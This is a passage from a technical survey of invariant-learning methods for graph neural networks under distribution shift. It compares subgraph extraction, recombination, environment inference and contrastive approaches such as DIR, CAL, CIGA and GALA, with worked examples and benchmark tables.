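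In the two-piece test environment, provisional labels from $G_c$ are right 75% of the time. Among graphs with a grid, 35% receive the provisional label +1. Correcting for the known error rate gives the true proportion, (0.35 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.20. The model has learned that a grid now usually means −1, and by reversing the spurious piece's association with the label it can reach 80% accuracy, five points more than with the invariant piece alone.

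This requires that $G_c$ and $G_s$ be independent once the label is known, which the team describes as a key limitation. The two-piece model satisfies this condition, but the condition generally fails under FIIF, where S depends directly on C. The printed formula for combining the predictions also has a sign error. It adds a term for the label's overall frequency, which Bayes' rule subtracts. The term is zero when the two labels are equally common. Otherwise, the error distorts the predicted probabilities but not the ranking of the graphs.

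SNIGL had the best score in every comparison that Chen and colleagues report. On Spurious-Motif with correlated node features and a bias of 0.9, it reached 78.2%, compared with 70.4% for the next best method and 49.6% for ERM. On GOOD-HIV, where the label is whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication, its ROC-AUC was 72.8% with new scaffolds, compared with 69.6% for ERM, and 63.4% with new sizes, compared with 59.2% for ERM.

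SNIGL has an advantage in these comparisons because it adapts to the unlabelled test graphs, which most of its competitors don't use. This adaptation helps more on some datasets than on others. Removing the second classifier lowered performance considerably on two small molecular datasets, Molsider and Molbace, but only slightly on GOOD-HIV, so most of the gain on GOOD-HIV must come from training.

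## Learning the subgraph by recombining or inferring environments

Without environment labels, a subgraph method needs another way to keep the extracted subgraph independent of the environment. Researchers developed two approaches in 2021 and 2022. One creates artificial environments by recombining parts of different training graphs or by editing a graph. The other infers which graphs share an environment and applies a penalty such as IRM or V-REx across the inferred groups. Recombining and inferring both start from the extractor's own split of each graph, which may be wrong early in training.

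### Scoring and selecting

In most of these methods, one GNN computes a vector for every node, and a small function turns the vectors into scores for the edges or nodes. The scores determine the subgraph, and a second GNN and a classifier use it to predict the label.

An early example is DIR (discovering invariant rationales), which Wu and colleagues introduced together with Spurious-Motif. It scores each edge by comparing the vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ of its two ends:

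$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_i^\top z_j)$$

DIR then keeps a fixed share r of the edges, those with the highest scores. The rest form the complement.

The cut makes training harder. Gradient descent adjusts a score based on how a small change in it affects the loss, but a small change almost never alters which edges are kept, so the gradient is zero. A common solution is to multiply the message along each kept edge by the edge's score. Raising a score from 0.80 to 0.81 then slightly strengthens the message, which changes the loss. Other methods replace the cut with a soft mask, under which a node with a score of 0.8 contributes 80% of its vector to the selected part and 20% to the complement.

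The prediction loss alone would allow the extractor to keep the entire graph, so most methods also control the size of the selection. DIR keeps a fixed share r of the edges, which is a drawback when graph size varies. Suppose r is 40% and the motif is a house, which has six edges. In a 30-edge graph, DIR keeps 12 edges, so at least six come from the base even if the ranking is perfect. In a 100-edge graph, it keeps 40, and at least 34 come from the base.

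### Recombining graphs in DIR

DIR splits every training graph into a selected part and its complement, and stores the complements in a memory bank. It then pairs the selected part of one graph with the complement of another and keeps the first graph's label. If the selected part is the motif that determines the label, such as a house, the label is still correct whatever base the motif is paired with. Across many such pairs, the base no longer predicts the label.

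DIR doesn't physically join the two pieces. A shared encoder and two classifiers turn each piece into a list of scores, one per label, and DIR multiplies the lists element by element:

$$\hat{y} = \hat{y}_c \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\hat{y}_s)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the motif gives "house" a score of 2 and the other two labels 0. If the complement is the base that usually accompanies houses, its factor for "house" might be 0.88. The combined score is then 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, and the probability of "house" is 74%. With a base that usually accompanies cycles, the factor might be 0.12 and the probability 39%. The second pair has a higher loss, which training can reduce by raising the motif's own score for "house".

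A separate loss trains the complement's classifier to predict the label of the graph the complement came from, so that this classifier learns the shortcut. This loss updates only that classifier. At test time, DIR ignores the complement and predicts from $\hat{y}_c$ alone.

The main objective has the same form as V-REx, with complements in place of environments:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_s[R_s] + \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}_s(R_s)$$

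$R_s$ is the average loss when DIR pairs every selected part with the same complement s. If the losses with three complements are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the mean is 0.4 and the variance is about 0.0067. A model with a loss of 0.41 on all three has a worse mean but no variance, so it scores better once the variance weight λ exceeds 1.5.

On Spurious-Motif, DIR beat ERM by an average of 5.1 points across four bias levels. Without the variance term, the gain was 3.6 points, so most of the benefit came from recombination. Absolute accuracy was still poor. At b = 0.9, DIR reached 39.87%, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the digit graphs of MNIST-75sp, it reached 20.36%, well above ERM's 12.71% but close to the 18.92% of V-REx with random groups.

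Wu and colleagues also tracked the selected subgraphs during training. The variance penalty first rose and then fell almost to zero. The selection improved quickly during the rise and changed little afterwards, while the predictor continued to adapt to it. An extractor that selects the wrong part of the graph early may therefore be unlikely to improve later.

### Recombining vectors in GREA and CAL

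Joining a piece of one molecule to a piece of another is difficult, since the result has to obey the rules of chemical bonding. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, recombine vectors instead. (This is not the team behind SuGAr.) Their method, GREA, gives each node v a score $m_v$ between 0 and 1, computes a vector $h_v$ for it with a second GNN, and forms two sums:

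$$h^{(r)} = \sum_v m_v h_v, \qquad h^{(e)} = \sum_v (1 - m_v)\, h_v$$

In GREA, $h_i^{(r)}$ represents the selected part of graph i, or rationale, and $h_i^{(e)}$ represents its complement. For every ordered pair of different graphs i and j in a training batch, GREA adds $h_i^{(r)}$ to $h_j^{(e)}$ and trains the classifier to predict graph i's label from the result. A batch of 32 graphs yields 992 artificial examples, each requiring only one vector addition. A second loss trains the classifier on $h_i^{(r)}$ alone, which GREA also uses at test time. A third loss penalizes the extractor when the average node score departs from a chosen target.

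With this shortcut, the selected atoms' vectors still contain traces of their old neighbours, as the middle carbon's did in ethanol, because GREA computes the node vectors on the entire graph. Replacing the complement's vector doesn't remove these traces, so a classifier could still use the original environment.

GREA's most striking result is on oxygen permeability, which Liu and colleagues predict for 595 polymers. Without recombination, the model explained 46% of the variance in the test data, and the results differed widely between runs. With recombination, it explained 94%. Because the team split the polymers at random, this shows that recombination helps when training data are scarce, but not whether it helps when the distribution shifts.

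CAL (causal attention learning), from Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, also adds vectors from different graphs, but it derives the operation from causal theory. In the training data, the causal part C and the shortcut S occur together, so an ordinary estimate of P(Y|C) averages over the shortcuts that usually accompany C. The backdoor adjustment, a standard formula in causal inference, averages over all shortcuts at their overall frequency instead:

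$$P(Y \mid do(C)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid C, s)\, P(s)$$

A classifier might give the correct label a probability of 0.95 when a house has its usual base and 0.35 when it doesn't. If 90% of houses have the usual base, the ordinary average is 0.89, which barely reflects the classifier's dependence on the base. If the three bases are equally common overall, the adjusted average is 0.55. Training on the adjusted average therefore penalizes this dependence much more.

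CAL samples shortcuts because nobody can list them all. It applies soft masks to nodes and edges, encodes the two masked graphs separately, and adds each causal vector to a randomly chosen complement vector. The adjustment depends on how well the masks separate C from S, because the formula assumes that they are already separate. Another loss is meant to enforce this separation by training a classifier on the complement to give every label the same probability. But the classifier can do this by ignoring its input, so a low loss doesn't prove that the complement lacks information about the label.

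Sui and colleagues tested CAL on SYN-b, a synthetic dataset of 8,000 graphs with four motifs and two kinds of base, a tree and a random graph. The parameter b is the share of house motifs with a tree base, and 1 − b is the share for the other three motifs. The training and validation sets have the same bias, which is more realistic than an unbiased validation set. The test set is balanced.

| Model | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 (no bias) | b = 0.9 |
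|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.94 | 90.94 | 86.00 |
| GCN with CAL | 89.38 | 95.12 | 93.31 |
| GIN | 87.50 | 96.74 | 89.62 |
| GIN with CAL | 93.19 | 96.94 | 95.25 |

GCN and GIN are common GNN architectures. CAL improves GCN by 7.3 points at b = 0.9, but also by 4.2 points when there is no bias to remove. The results for GIN are better evidence of robustness, since CAL adds 5.6 points at b = 0.9 and only 0.2 without bias. A plain GCN often mistook other motifs on trees for houses, and CAL, as expected, made this mistake much less common. When Sui and colleagues added each graph's own complement instead of a random one, accuracy dropped severely but stayed above the plain GCN's.

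SYN-b is an easier test than Spurious-Motif. At b = 0.9, its base carries about 0.41 of the 2 bits needed to determine the label, a much smaller share than in Spurious-Motif.

Some researchers have since gone back to recombining actual graphs. In *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that adding vectors doesn't produce diverse enough environments. Their method, GRBE, mixes the complements of different graphs, then attaches the new complement to a selected subgraph. They report average improvements over earlier methods of 7.65% in identifying the rationale and 6.11% in classification.

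### When the extractor selects the wrong part

All these methods keep the label of the graph that supplied the selected part. If the extractor selects the spurious part, recombination breaks the invariant part's correlation with the label instead of the spurious part's. Chen and colleagues (2023) prove this for two-piece graphs, in which the invariant piece $G_c$ disagrees with the label with probability α and the spurious piece $G_s$ with probability β. Pooling training environments with (α, β) = (0.25, 0.10) and (0.25, 0.20) gives (0.25, 0.15).

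If the extractor swaps the two pieces, it selects $G_s$ and treats $G_c$ as the complement. A recombined graph then contains $G_s$ and the label from graph i, and $G_c$ from graph j. The spurious piece keeps its own label, so it still mismatches the label 15% of the time. The invariant piece comes from an unrelated graph, so it mismatches the label half the time. The new environment is therefore (0.5, 0.15), in which the invariant piece carries no information about the label and the spurious piece is as predictive as before.

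The table follows from the definition by arithmetic, for a training set in which half the graphs are original and half are recombined.

| Training data | Accuracy using $G_c$ | Accuracy using $G_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original graphs only | 75% | 85% |
| With recombined graphs, correct split | 75% | 67.5% |
| With recombined graphs, swapped split | 62.5% | 85% |

Recombination thus reinforces whichever split the extractor already has. In this example, the extractor probably starts with the wrong split, because $G_s$ predicts the label better in the original data.

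The variance term in DIR cannot correct the swap. A predictor that uses only $G_s$ errs on 15% of the recombined graphs, whichever complement DIR attaches, so the variance is zero. The correct split also gives zero variance, but its error rate is 25%. Measured by error rate, DIR's objective is therefore lower for the wrong split. On Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, the objective is lower for the correct split, since predicting from the motif gives no errors and predicting from the base gives 10%. DIR assumes that the causal part alone determines the label, which holds on Spurious-Motif but not in the two-piece example, a case of PIIF.

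In practice, extractors tend to mix the parts rather than swap them. At b = 0.9 on Spurious-Motif, only 19% of DIR's five highest-ranked selections belonged to the motif. Chen and colleagues note that the problem also arises with such mixtures. If the selected part contains some of $G_s$, keeping the label strengthens that fragment's correlation with the label.

Even after a correct split, recombination can produce false labels when a group's effect depends on its surroundings. If an extractor selects the −OH group of phenol and recombination attaches it to the carbon chain of ethanol, the new example is labeled "acidic" but behaves like a simple alcohol. *Soft causal learning for generalized molecule property prediction* (2025) makes a related point, describing the association between subgraphs and molecular properties as complex, and proposes to model the environment explicitly.

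### Guessing environments from the complement

The alternative to recombination is to infer environments by grouping the existing graphs. An extractor splits each graph into a candidate invariant subgraph and its complement, an encoder turns the complements into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups graphs with similar complements. Training then treats the groups as environments and applies an invariance penalty across them. As the extractor improves, the complements change, which changes the groups.

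Two methods from 2022 infer environments from the training data. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) introduced graph invariant learning (GIL) for graphs in general. *Learning Substructure Invariance for Out-of-Distribution Molecular Representations* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues) introduced MoleOOD for molecules, where new scaffolds are a typical source of new environments.

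In the earlier PIIF example, one laboratory adds a side chain to compounds that proved active, and the other adds it to compounds that failed. Grouping can work here if each laboratory also uses its own scaffold, because the scaffold then indicates the environment. Clustering by scaffold separates the two laboratories, so the side chain predicts activity in one group and inactivity in the other. A penalty such as V-REx can detect this reversal, which shows that the side chain is a shortcut.

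Clustering can fail if the complement contains only the shortcut. In Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, perfect clusters would be trees, ladders and wheels. A rule that uses only the base is wrong on 10% of each cluster, so it passes the tests of both V-REx and IRM, just as it did with random groups. The motif also passes both tests and makes fewer errors, so the grouping does no harm here and may even help in practice. When Sui and colleagues gave IRM annotations of the spurious subgraphs on SYN-b, it was about as robust to the bias as CAL.

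On two-piece graphs, the same grouping is harmful. Take the pooled environment (0.25, 0.15) and cluster the graphs by whether they contain a grid or a hexagon. Among graphs with a grid, a house means +1 with a probability of 94%. Among graphs with a hexagon, it does so with a probability of only 35%. The invariant piece now appears unstable, and IRM penalizes it, while $G_s$ has a constant relation to the label by construction. (Both percentages follow from Bayes' rule, given that the two pieces err independently.)

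One way to exclude such groupings is to require that the inferred environment add information about the label. *Improving out-of-distribution generalization in graphs via hierarchical semantic environments* (2024) uses a loss based on this condition:

$$H(Y \mid X_v) - H(Y \mid X_v, E) > 0$$

$X_v$ stands for the variant part of the graph and E for the inferred environment. If E depends only on $X_v$, as in the clusters above, the difference is zero and the condition fails. The true environments of the two-piece example satisfy the condition, but the difference is only about 0.014 bits, so with few training graphs an algorithm could easily confuse it with noise.

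The same method infers environments at several levels, from fine to coarse. DrugOOD's scaffold data contain 6,881 scaffolds, and most pairs have little in common: their average Tanimoto similarity, a measure of shared chemical features from 0 to 1, is 0.13. Treating every scaffold as its own environment would leave few molecules in each. A hierarchy can instead group related scaffolds while keeping distant ones apart.

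### One graph and many neighbourhoods

In node classification, the training data are often a single large graph, such as a citation network in which each paper is labeled with its subject area. *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022; a different team from the one behind DIR) turns this graph into many inputs, one for each node. The input for node v is its ego-graph, which consists of the nodes within L steps of v and the edges between them. All of these inputs come from the same environment.

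A small linear model illustrates what goes wrong with ERM. Each node has two features. The label is the average of the first feature over the node and its neighbours, plus noise. The second feature is a consequence of the label. It equals the average label of the node and its neighbours, plus noise and a disturbance that varies with the environment. In a citation network, the first feature could be where a paper appeared and the second its citation index. If σ is the standard deviation of the disturbance across environments, ERM gives the two features these weights:

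$$\theta_1 = \frac{1 + \sigma^2}{2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{1}{2 + \sigma^2}$$

The correct weights are 1 on the invariant feature and 0 on the spurious one. With σ = 1, ERM gives 2/3 and 1/3, and as σ approaches zero, both weights approach 1/2. So the model relies most on the spurious feature when that feature has varied least.

Minimizing the variance of the risk across environments removes this reliance. But a model with both weights at zero would also have the same risk in every environment of this example, so minimizing the variance alone is not enough. The method, called EERM (explore-to-extrapolate risk minimization), therefore minimizes a combination of the variance and the average risk.

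To obtain several environments from one graph, EERM trains K generators that add and delete edges. If A is the adjacency matrix and $\bar{A}$ has a 1 for every pair of nodes without an edge, generator k produces

$$A^k = A + B^k \circ (\bar{A} - A)$$

Here ∘ is element-wise multiplication. Wherever $B^k$ has a 1, an existing edge disappears or a missing one appears. With $L_k$ for the loss on edited graph k, the GNN and the generators have opposing goals:

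$$\text{GNN:} \;\; \min_\theta \; \mathrm{Var}_k(L_k) + \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k \qquad\qquad \text{generators:} \;\; \max \; \mathrm{Var}_k(L_k)$$

The generators learn to make edits that cause the current GNN to perform unevenly across the edited graphs, and the GNN learns to perform evenly on them. Adding or deleting an edge is a discrete choice, so gradients can't pass through it. EERM therefore trains the generators with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that tries out edits and makes those that increased the variance in the GNN's performance more likely. A limit on the number of edits keeps the graphs close to the original.

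EERM has no extractor, so it cannot confuse a causal part with a spurious one. But it keeps every node's label after changing the node's neighbourhood, and that label can then be wrong, even in the linear example. Suppose the first features of a node and its two neighbours are 1, 1 and 4. Their average is 2, so the label is about 2. If a generator deletes the edge to the neighbour with the 4, the average falls to 1 but the label stays the same, and EERM trains the GNN on a wrong label. The generators also leave node features unchanged, so they can simulate a shift in those features only indirectly, by changing which nodes are neighbours. Even so, Wu and colleagues report that EERM consistently outperformed ERM on unfamiliar data with five GNN architectures.

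### Comparing the shapes of subgraphs

Sui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification*, address spurious features that happen to have the same relation to the label in every training environment. Comparing errors between those environments cannot expose such features. Their method, UIL, also uses the subgraph's shape as evidence. It assumes that the causal parts of graphs with the same label follow one pattern in every environment, while the accidental parts are irregular. For example, acidic molecules often contain a −COOH group.

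UIL combines most of the techniques above. It applies soft masks to nodes and edges, and training adjusts the share of the graph that the masks keep. It adds each selected part's vector to the complement vectors of other graphs, as GREA does. It also infers environments by clustering the complement vectors with K-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats.

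The new step compares subgraphs between the inferred environments. For each label y and environment e, UIL aligns the selected subgraphs by ordering their nodes according to the edge scores. It then estimates a matrix $W_e^y$ of edge probabilities, which approximates a graphon, and penalizes differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{str} = \sum_{y} \sum_{e, e'} \big\lVert W_e^y - W_{e'}^y \big\rVert_F$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries.

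Sui and colleagues argue that this penalty removes irregular edges outside the causal part. In their model, the extractor selects the causal part plus random edges that each appear with probability p, and minimizing the penalty drives p towards zero. But the expected matrix is the same in both environments for any p, so the penalty falls with p only because fewer random edges mean less sampling noise. Averaging over more graphs also reduces that noise, which weakens the argument. The penalty would also fail to remove a spurious part with a regular shape, such as the same ring in every training environment.

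Sui and colleagues added random subgraphs to SYN-b, with p = 0.001 in training and 0.003 in the test. UIL located the causal part more precisely and classified more accurately than the recombination methods. They also measured how much the selected subgraphs differed between environments on Motif, another dataset of motifs attached to bases. The average distance was 4.65 for UIL, 6.05 for GREA, 7.78 for CAL and 7.90 for DIR, compared with 2.20 for the true causal parts. UIL's lower distance is unsurprising, since its training penalizes a distance of this kind.

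The test accuracies in the table are more informative. They are percentages, with standard deviations over ten runs in brackets. All methods use GIN. CMNIST consists of coloured digits converted to graphs.

| Method | Motif, base shift | Motif, size shift | CMNIST, colour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.44 (2.54) | 70.75 (2.32) | 28.60 (1.87) |
| DIR | 72.14 (6.37) | 56.28 (7.83) | 33.20 (6.17) |
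| GREA | 80.60 (2.49) | 73.31 (1.85) | 29.02 (3.26) |
| CAL | 81.94 (1.20) | 71.44 (2.86) | 27.99 (3.24) |
| UIL | 86.97 (1.67) | 74.80 (4.81) | 35.68 (2.43) |

DIR falls 9 points below ERM under the base shift and 14 under the size shift, so its advantage on Spurious-Motif did not carry over to a similar dataset. GREA and CAL stay within 3 points of ERM throughout. UIL beats ERM by 4 to 7 points, but its lead over GREA under the size shift is small compared with the spread between runs.

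With only recombination or only the comparison of shapes, UIL was sometimes less accurate than ERM. The number of inferred environments made little difference, so it is unclear how much of UIL's gain depends on inferring them correctly.

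## When the subgraph can be identified without environment labels

Recombination and clustering both depend on the extractor's early guesses. Better training might correct a bad guess, but for some datasets no algorithm can reliably find the invariant subgraph, because the data fit two answers equally well. Chen and colleagues proved this for two-piece graphs in 2023. A method without environment labels must therefore assume something about which part is invariant, and it works only where that assumption holds.

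### Two explanations for the same data

In the two-piece graphs, call the house or cycle the house piece and the grid or hexagon the grid piece. Suppose the house piece is invariant and mismatches the label 20% of the time, while the grid piece is spurious and mismatches it 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. In the notation (α, $\beta_e$), the environments are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). With environment labels, the invariant piece is easy to identify because only the grid piece's mismatch rate changes between environments.

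Without those labels, two equally large environments merge into one dataset, (0.2, 0.2). By arithmetic, 10,000 graphs then divide as follows:

| | Grid piece matches the label | Grid piece does not |
|---|---|---|
| House piece matches the label | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| House piece does not | 1,600 | 400 |

If the roles are reversed, the grid piece is invariant with an error rate of 20%, and the house piece has an error rate of 10% in one environment and 30% in the other. The table stays the same. An algorithm that sees only graphs and labels receives the same input in both cases, so it selects the same piece, which is spurious in one of them. This is no better than choosing at random. A larger sample or a more powerful network can't improve on it, because the two distributions are identical.

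In 2022, Lin and colleagues described similar failures for non-graph data. They proposed using auxiliary information about each example, which graph datasets often lack.

### Variation sufficiency and variation consistency

To rule out such cases, Chen and colleagues introduce two assumptions about the training environments. Variation sufficiency requires that every spurious subgraph change its relation to the label somewhere in the training data. For any $G_s$, there must be two training environments $e_1$ and $e_2$ such that

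$$P^{e_1}(Y|G_s) \neq P^{e_2}(Y|G_s) \quad \text{and} \quad P^{e_1}(Y|G_c) = P^{e_2}(Y|G_c)$$

Without this variation, comparing environments cannot reveal the shortcut, even with correct environment labels. Spurious-Motif with a single bias b lacks this variation because it has only one training environment.

Variation consistency concerns how closely each part is tied to the label. In every training environment,

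$$H(C|Y) \neq H(S|Y)$$

A low entropy means that the label almost determines the part. In two-piece graphs, the entropy depends only on the error rate. It is 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.72 at 20% and 0.88 at 30%. The condition as written therefore allows the example above, since 0.72 differs from both 0.47 and 0.88. The accompanying explanation gives a stronger version, which requires the same part to be more closely tied to the label in every environment. The example violates this requirement because the grid piece is the more closely tied part in one environment and the less closely tied part in the other. From here on, "the condition" means the stronger version.

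Chen and colleagues consider it realistic for molecules, where they expect the data collection process to keep the order between a functional group and a scaffold from reversing. They call the two assumptions minimal because no algorithm can succeed on all two-piece data if either one is dropped. This makes the assumptions necessary but doesn't show that they are sufficient.

### How CIGA compares graphs with the same label

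CIGA, which Chen and colleagues published in 2022, makes a stronger assumption about the same entropies:

$$H(C|Y) \leq H(S|Y)$$

The invariant part must be at least as closely tied to the label as the spurious part. Suppose two graphs from different environments have the same cause C. Their invariant subgraphs resemble each other because of C, while their spurious subgraphs reflect different environments. If the extractor can keep only a limited number of edges, every spurious edge it keeps takes the place of an invariant one and makes the two selected subgraphs less alike. The extractor should therefore choose subgraphs that share as much information as possible.

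The training data contain neither C nor E. CIGA uses the label in place of C and draws both graphs from the pooled data, which gives its first version:

$$\max_{f_c,\, g} \; I(\hat{G}_c; Y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{G}_c \in \arg\max_{|\hat{G}_c| \leq s_c} I(\hat{G}_c; \tilde{G}_c \,|\, Y)$$

Here $\tilde{G}_c$ is the subgraph selected from another graph with the same label, and $s_c$ is the size of the invariant subgraph, which this version assumes is the same for all graphs. Graphs with different causes should also yield different selections, but this needs no separate term because the selections couldn't predict the label if they all looked alike.

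Taken literally, the inner term is always zero, because two graphs drawn independently from one class share no information beyond their label. The loss that CIGA actually minimizes is more useful. It's a contrastive loss, which compares the similarity φ of two same-label selections with their similarity to M selections from graphs with other labels:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\phi(h, \tilde{h})}}{e^{\phi(h, \tilde{h})} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{\phi(h, h_i)}}$$

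The vectors h, $\tilde{h}$ and $h_i$ represent the selected subgraphs. Suppose three graphs have other labels, each with a similarity of 0. If the same-label pair has a similarity of 2, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If its similarity is also 0, the fraction is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. Training thus favours parts that recur within a class and differ between classes.

The size limit is a weakness, since nobody usually knows the size of the invariant subgraph, and it can vary between graphs. Without a limit, the entire graph would be a solution. The second version removes the limit and adds a term for the remainder, $\hat{G}_s = G - \hat{G}_c$:

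$$\max_{f_c,\, g} \; I(\hat{G}_c; Y) + I(\hat{G}_s; Y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{G}_c \in \arg\max I(\hat{G}_c; \tilde{G}_c \,|\, Y), \quad I(\hat{G}_s; Y) \leq I(\hat{G}_c; Y)$$

The new term increases the objective when the remainder predicts the label. If the extractor selects spurious pieces, the remainder loses information and the objective falls. The inequality keeps the extractor from leaving the invariant part in the remainder. In practice, CIGA adds the remainder's prediction loss only for graphs on which the selected part predicts at least as well. CAL does the reverse and trains the remainder to give every label the same probability.

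The accompanying theorem states that any solution of either version minimizes the risk in the worst environment. It assumes the causal model with its invertible steps and an equal number of graphs from each training environment. For the first version, it also assumes the fixed subgraph size.

CIGA's results on Spurious-Motif are below, in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets. CNC is an earlier method that applies a contrastive loss without first extracting a subgraph. In the "Mixed" test, the node features also correlate with the label.

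| Method | Structure, 0.33 | Structure, 0.60 | Structure, 0.90 | Mixed, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.49 (3.50) | 55.48 (4.84) | 49.64 (4.63) | 41.36 (3.29) |
| CNC | 70.44 (2.55) | 66.79 (9.42) | 50.25 (10.7) | 41.58 (1.90) |
| CIGA, first version | 71.07 (3.60) | 63.23 (9.61) | 51.78 (7.29) | 49.01 (9.92) |
| CIGA, second version | 77.33 (9.13) | 69.29 (3.06) | 63.41 (7.38) | 54.25 (5.38) |

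At a structural bias of 0.90, the second version reaches 63.41%, about 14 points more than ERM but 25 points below the oracle's 88.70%. The first version gains only two points over ERM there, well within the spread between runs. CNC does about as well as the first version on structural shifts, so the contrastive loss alone could account for the first version's gain on those shifts. The term for the remainder seems to matter most at high bias.

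Spurious-Motif suits CIGA even at its highest bias. The motif and the label determine each other, so H(C|Y) is zero, whereas H(S|Y) is about 0.57 bits at b = 0.9. In two-piece graphs, H(S|Y) can be lower than H(C|Y). In the pooled environment (0.25, 0.15), two graphs with the same label have matching invariant pieces 62.5% of the time and matching spurious pieces 74.5% of the time. A loss that rewards selecting what same-label graphs have in common then favors the spurious piece.

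### The opposite assumption in DisC

DisC (Fan et al., 2022) assumes that the spurious part of a graph is more closely tied to the label than the invariant part. It extracts the spurious part first and treats the rest as invariant. To encourage the model to learn the dominant pattern, DisC uses generalized cross-entropy, a loss that gives more weight to graphs the model already predicts confidently. It multiplies the usual gradient by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct label. With $q = 0.7$, a graph with $p = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.93, and one with $p = 0.2$ has a weight of 0.32. Graphs that don't fit the spurious pattern therefore have less influence on what DisC extracts first.

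CIGA and DisC would select different subgraphs from the same two-piece dataset. To choose between the methods, a user has to know whether the invariant or the spurious correlation is stronger, and can rarely tell this from the data without environment labels.

### How GALA uses an assistant's mistakes

Chen and colleagues designed GALA (graph invariant learning assistant) to handle both orders. It keeps CIGA's contrastive loss but changes which graphs it compares. An assistant, usually an ordinary GNN, first learns to predict the labels with ERM. GALA then splits the training graphs into a positive set, which the assistant predicts correctly, and a negative set, which it gets wrong. If the assistant relies on a shortcut, the shortcut points to the correct label in the positive set and to a wrong label in the negative set. The extractor therefore looks for what graphs with the same label share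 across the two sets:

$$\max_{f_c,\, g} \; I(\hat{G}_c; Y) \quad \text{such that} \quad g \in \arg\max_{|\hat{G}_c^p| \leq s_c} I(\hat{G}_c^p; \hat{G}_c^n \,|\, Y)$$

The superscripts p and n mark subgraphs from the positive and negative sets.

In the pooled environment (0.25, 0.15), the best predictor uses the grid piece, so an ideal assistant predicts 85% of the graphs correctly. Every graph labeled +1 has a grid in the positive set and a hexagon in the negative set. The house piece matches the label 75% of the time in both sets. The table gives calculated rates for how often the pieces match in two graphs with the same label.

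| How the method pairs graphs | Invariant pieces match | Spurious pieces match |
|---|---|---|
| CIGA: any two | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| GALA: one from each set | 62.5% | 0% |

GALA removes the spurious subgraph's advantage by changing how it pairs graphs during training. It pulls together graphs that have the same label but different predictions from the assistant model. It pushes apart graphs that have different labels but the same prediction, since these probably contain the same spurious subgraph.

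An assistant model that fits the training data too well makes few mistakes, so the negative set is tiny. GALA can compensate by repeating the graphs in the smaller set. It uses only the wrongly predicted graphs as starting points for comparisons. It can also cluster the assistant's graph vectors and use the clusters in place of the assistant's predictions. Clusters worked better when the assistant had learned the shortcut well, but they matched the environments poorly on molecular datasets with many environments.

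### Accuracy on two-piece graphs

The experiments use a version of two-piece graphs with three labels (house, cycle and crane). Each dataset is denoted {a, b}, where a is the strength of the invariant correlation and b is the strength of the spurious one. Higher numbers mean fewer mismatches. The training set has 9,000 graphs, and the test set has a spurious strength of 0.33. XGNN is an extractor and a predictor trained with ERM alone, and GSAT is an information bottleneck method. The figures are test accuracies in per cent over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

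| Method | a = 0.8, b = 0.6 | a = 0.8, b = 0.7 | a = 0.8, b = 0.9 | a = 0.7, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.33 (0.47) | 75.65 (1.62) | 51.37 (1.20) | 42.73 (3.82) |
| IRM | 78.32 (0.70) | 75.13 (0.77) | 50.76 (2.56) | 41.32 (2.50) |
| V-REx | 77.69 (0.38) | 74.96 (1.40) | 49.47 (3.36) | 41.65 (2.78) |
| XGNN | 83.84 (0.59) | 83.05 (0.20) | 53.37 (1.32) | 38.28 (1.71) |
| GREA | 82.86 (0.50) | 82.72 (0.50) | 50.34 (1.74) | 39.01 (1.21) |
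| CAL | 76.98 (6.03) | 62.95 (8.58) | 51.57 (6.33) | 46.23 (3.93) |
| GSAT | 80.54 (0.88) | 78.11 (1.23) | 48.63 (2.18) | 36.62 (0.87) |
| GIL | 83.51 (0.41) | 82.67 (1.18) | 51.76 (4.32) | 40.07 (2.61) |
| MoleOOD | 49.93 (2.25) | 49.85 (7.31) | 38.49 (4.25) | 34.81 (1.65) |
| DisC | 60.47 (17.9) | 54.29 (15.0) | 45.06 (7.82) | 39.42 (8.59) |
| CIGA | 84.03 (0.53) | 83.21 (0.30) | 57.87 (3.38) | 43.62 (3.20) |
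| GALA | 84.27 (0.34) | 83.65 (0.44) | 76.42 (3.53) | 72.50 (1.06) |
| Oracle | 84.73 (0.36) | 85.42 (0.25) | 84.28 (0.15) | 78.38 (0.19) |

When the invariant correlation is stronger, CIGA and GALA come close to the oracle, but so does XGNN. GREA and GIL score slightly below XGNN. The advantage of GREA and GIL over ERM on these datasets therefore seems to come from having an extractor, and recombining or inferring environments gave no measurable improvement.

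When the spurious correlation is stronger, only GALA stays accurate. On {0.7, 0.9}, it scores 72.50%, about 29 points above CIGA and six below the oracle. GREA and GIL fall below ERM. GREA's result is consistent with the earlier calculation that recombination reinforces a wrong split.

MoleOOD does poorly on every dataset, even where an ordinary GNN is 77% accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that it fails to infer reliable environments. But GIL also infers environments and reaches 83.51% on the easiest dataset, so it may matter more that MoleOOD was the only subgraph method in the comparison without the common extractor.

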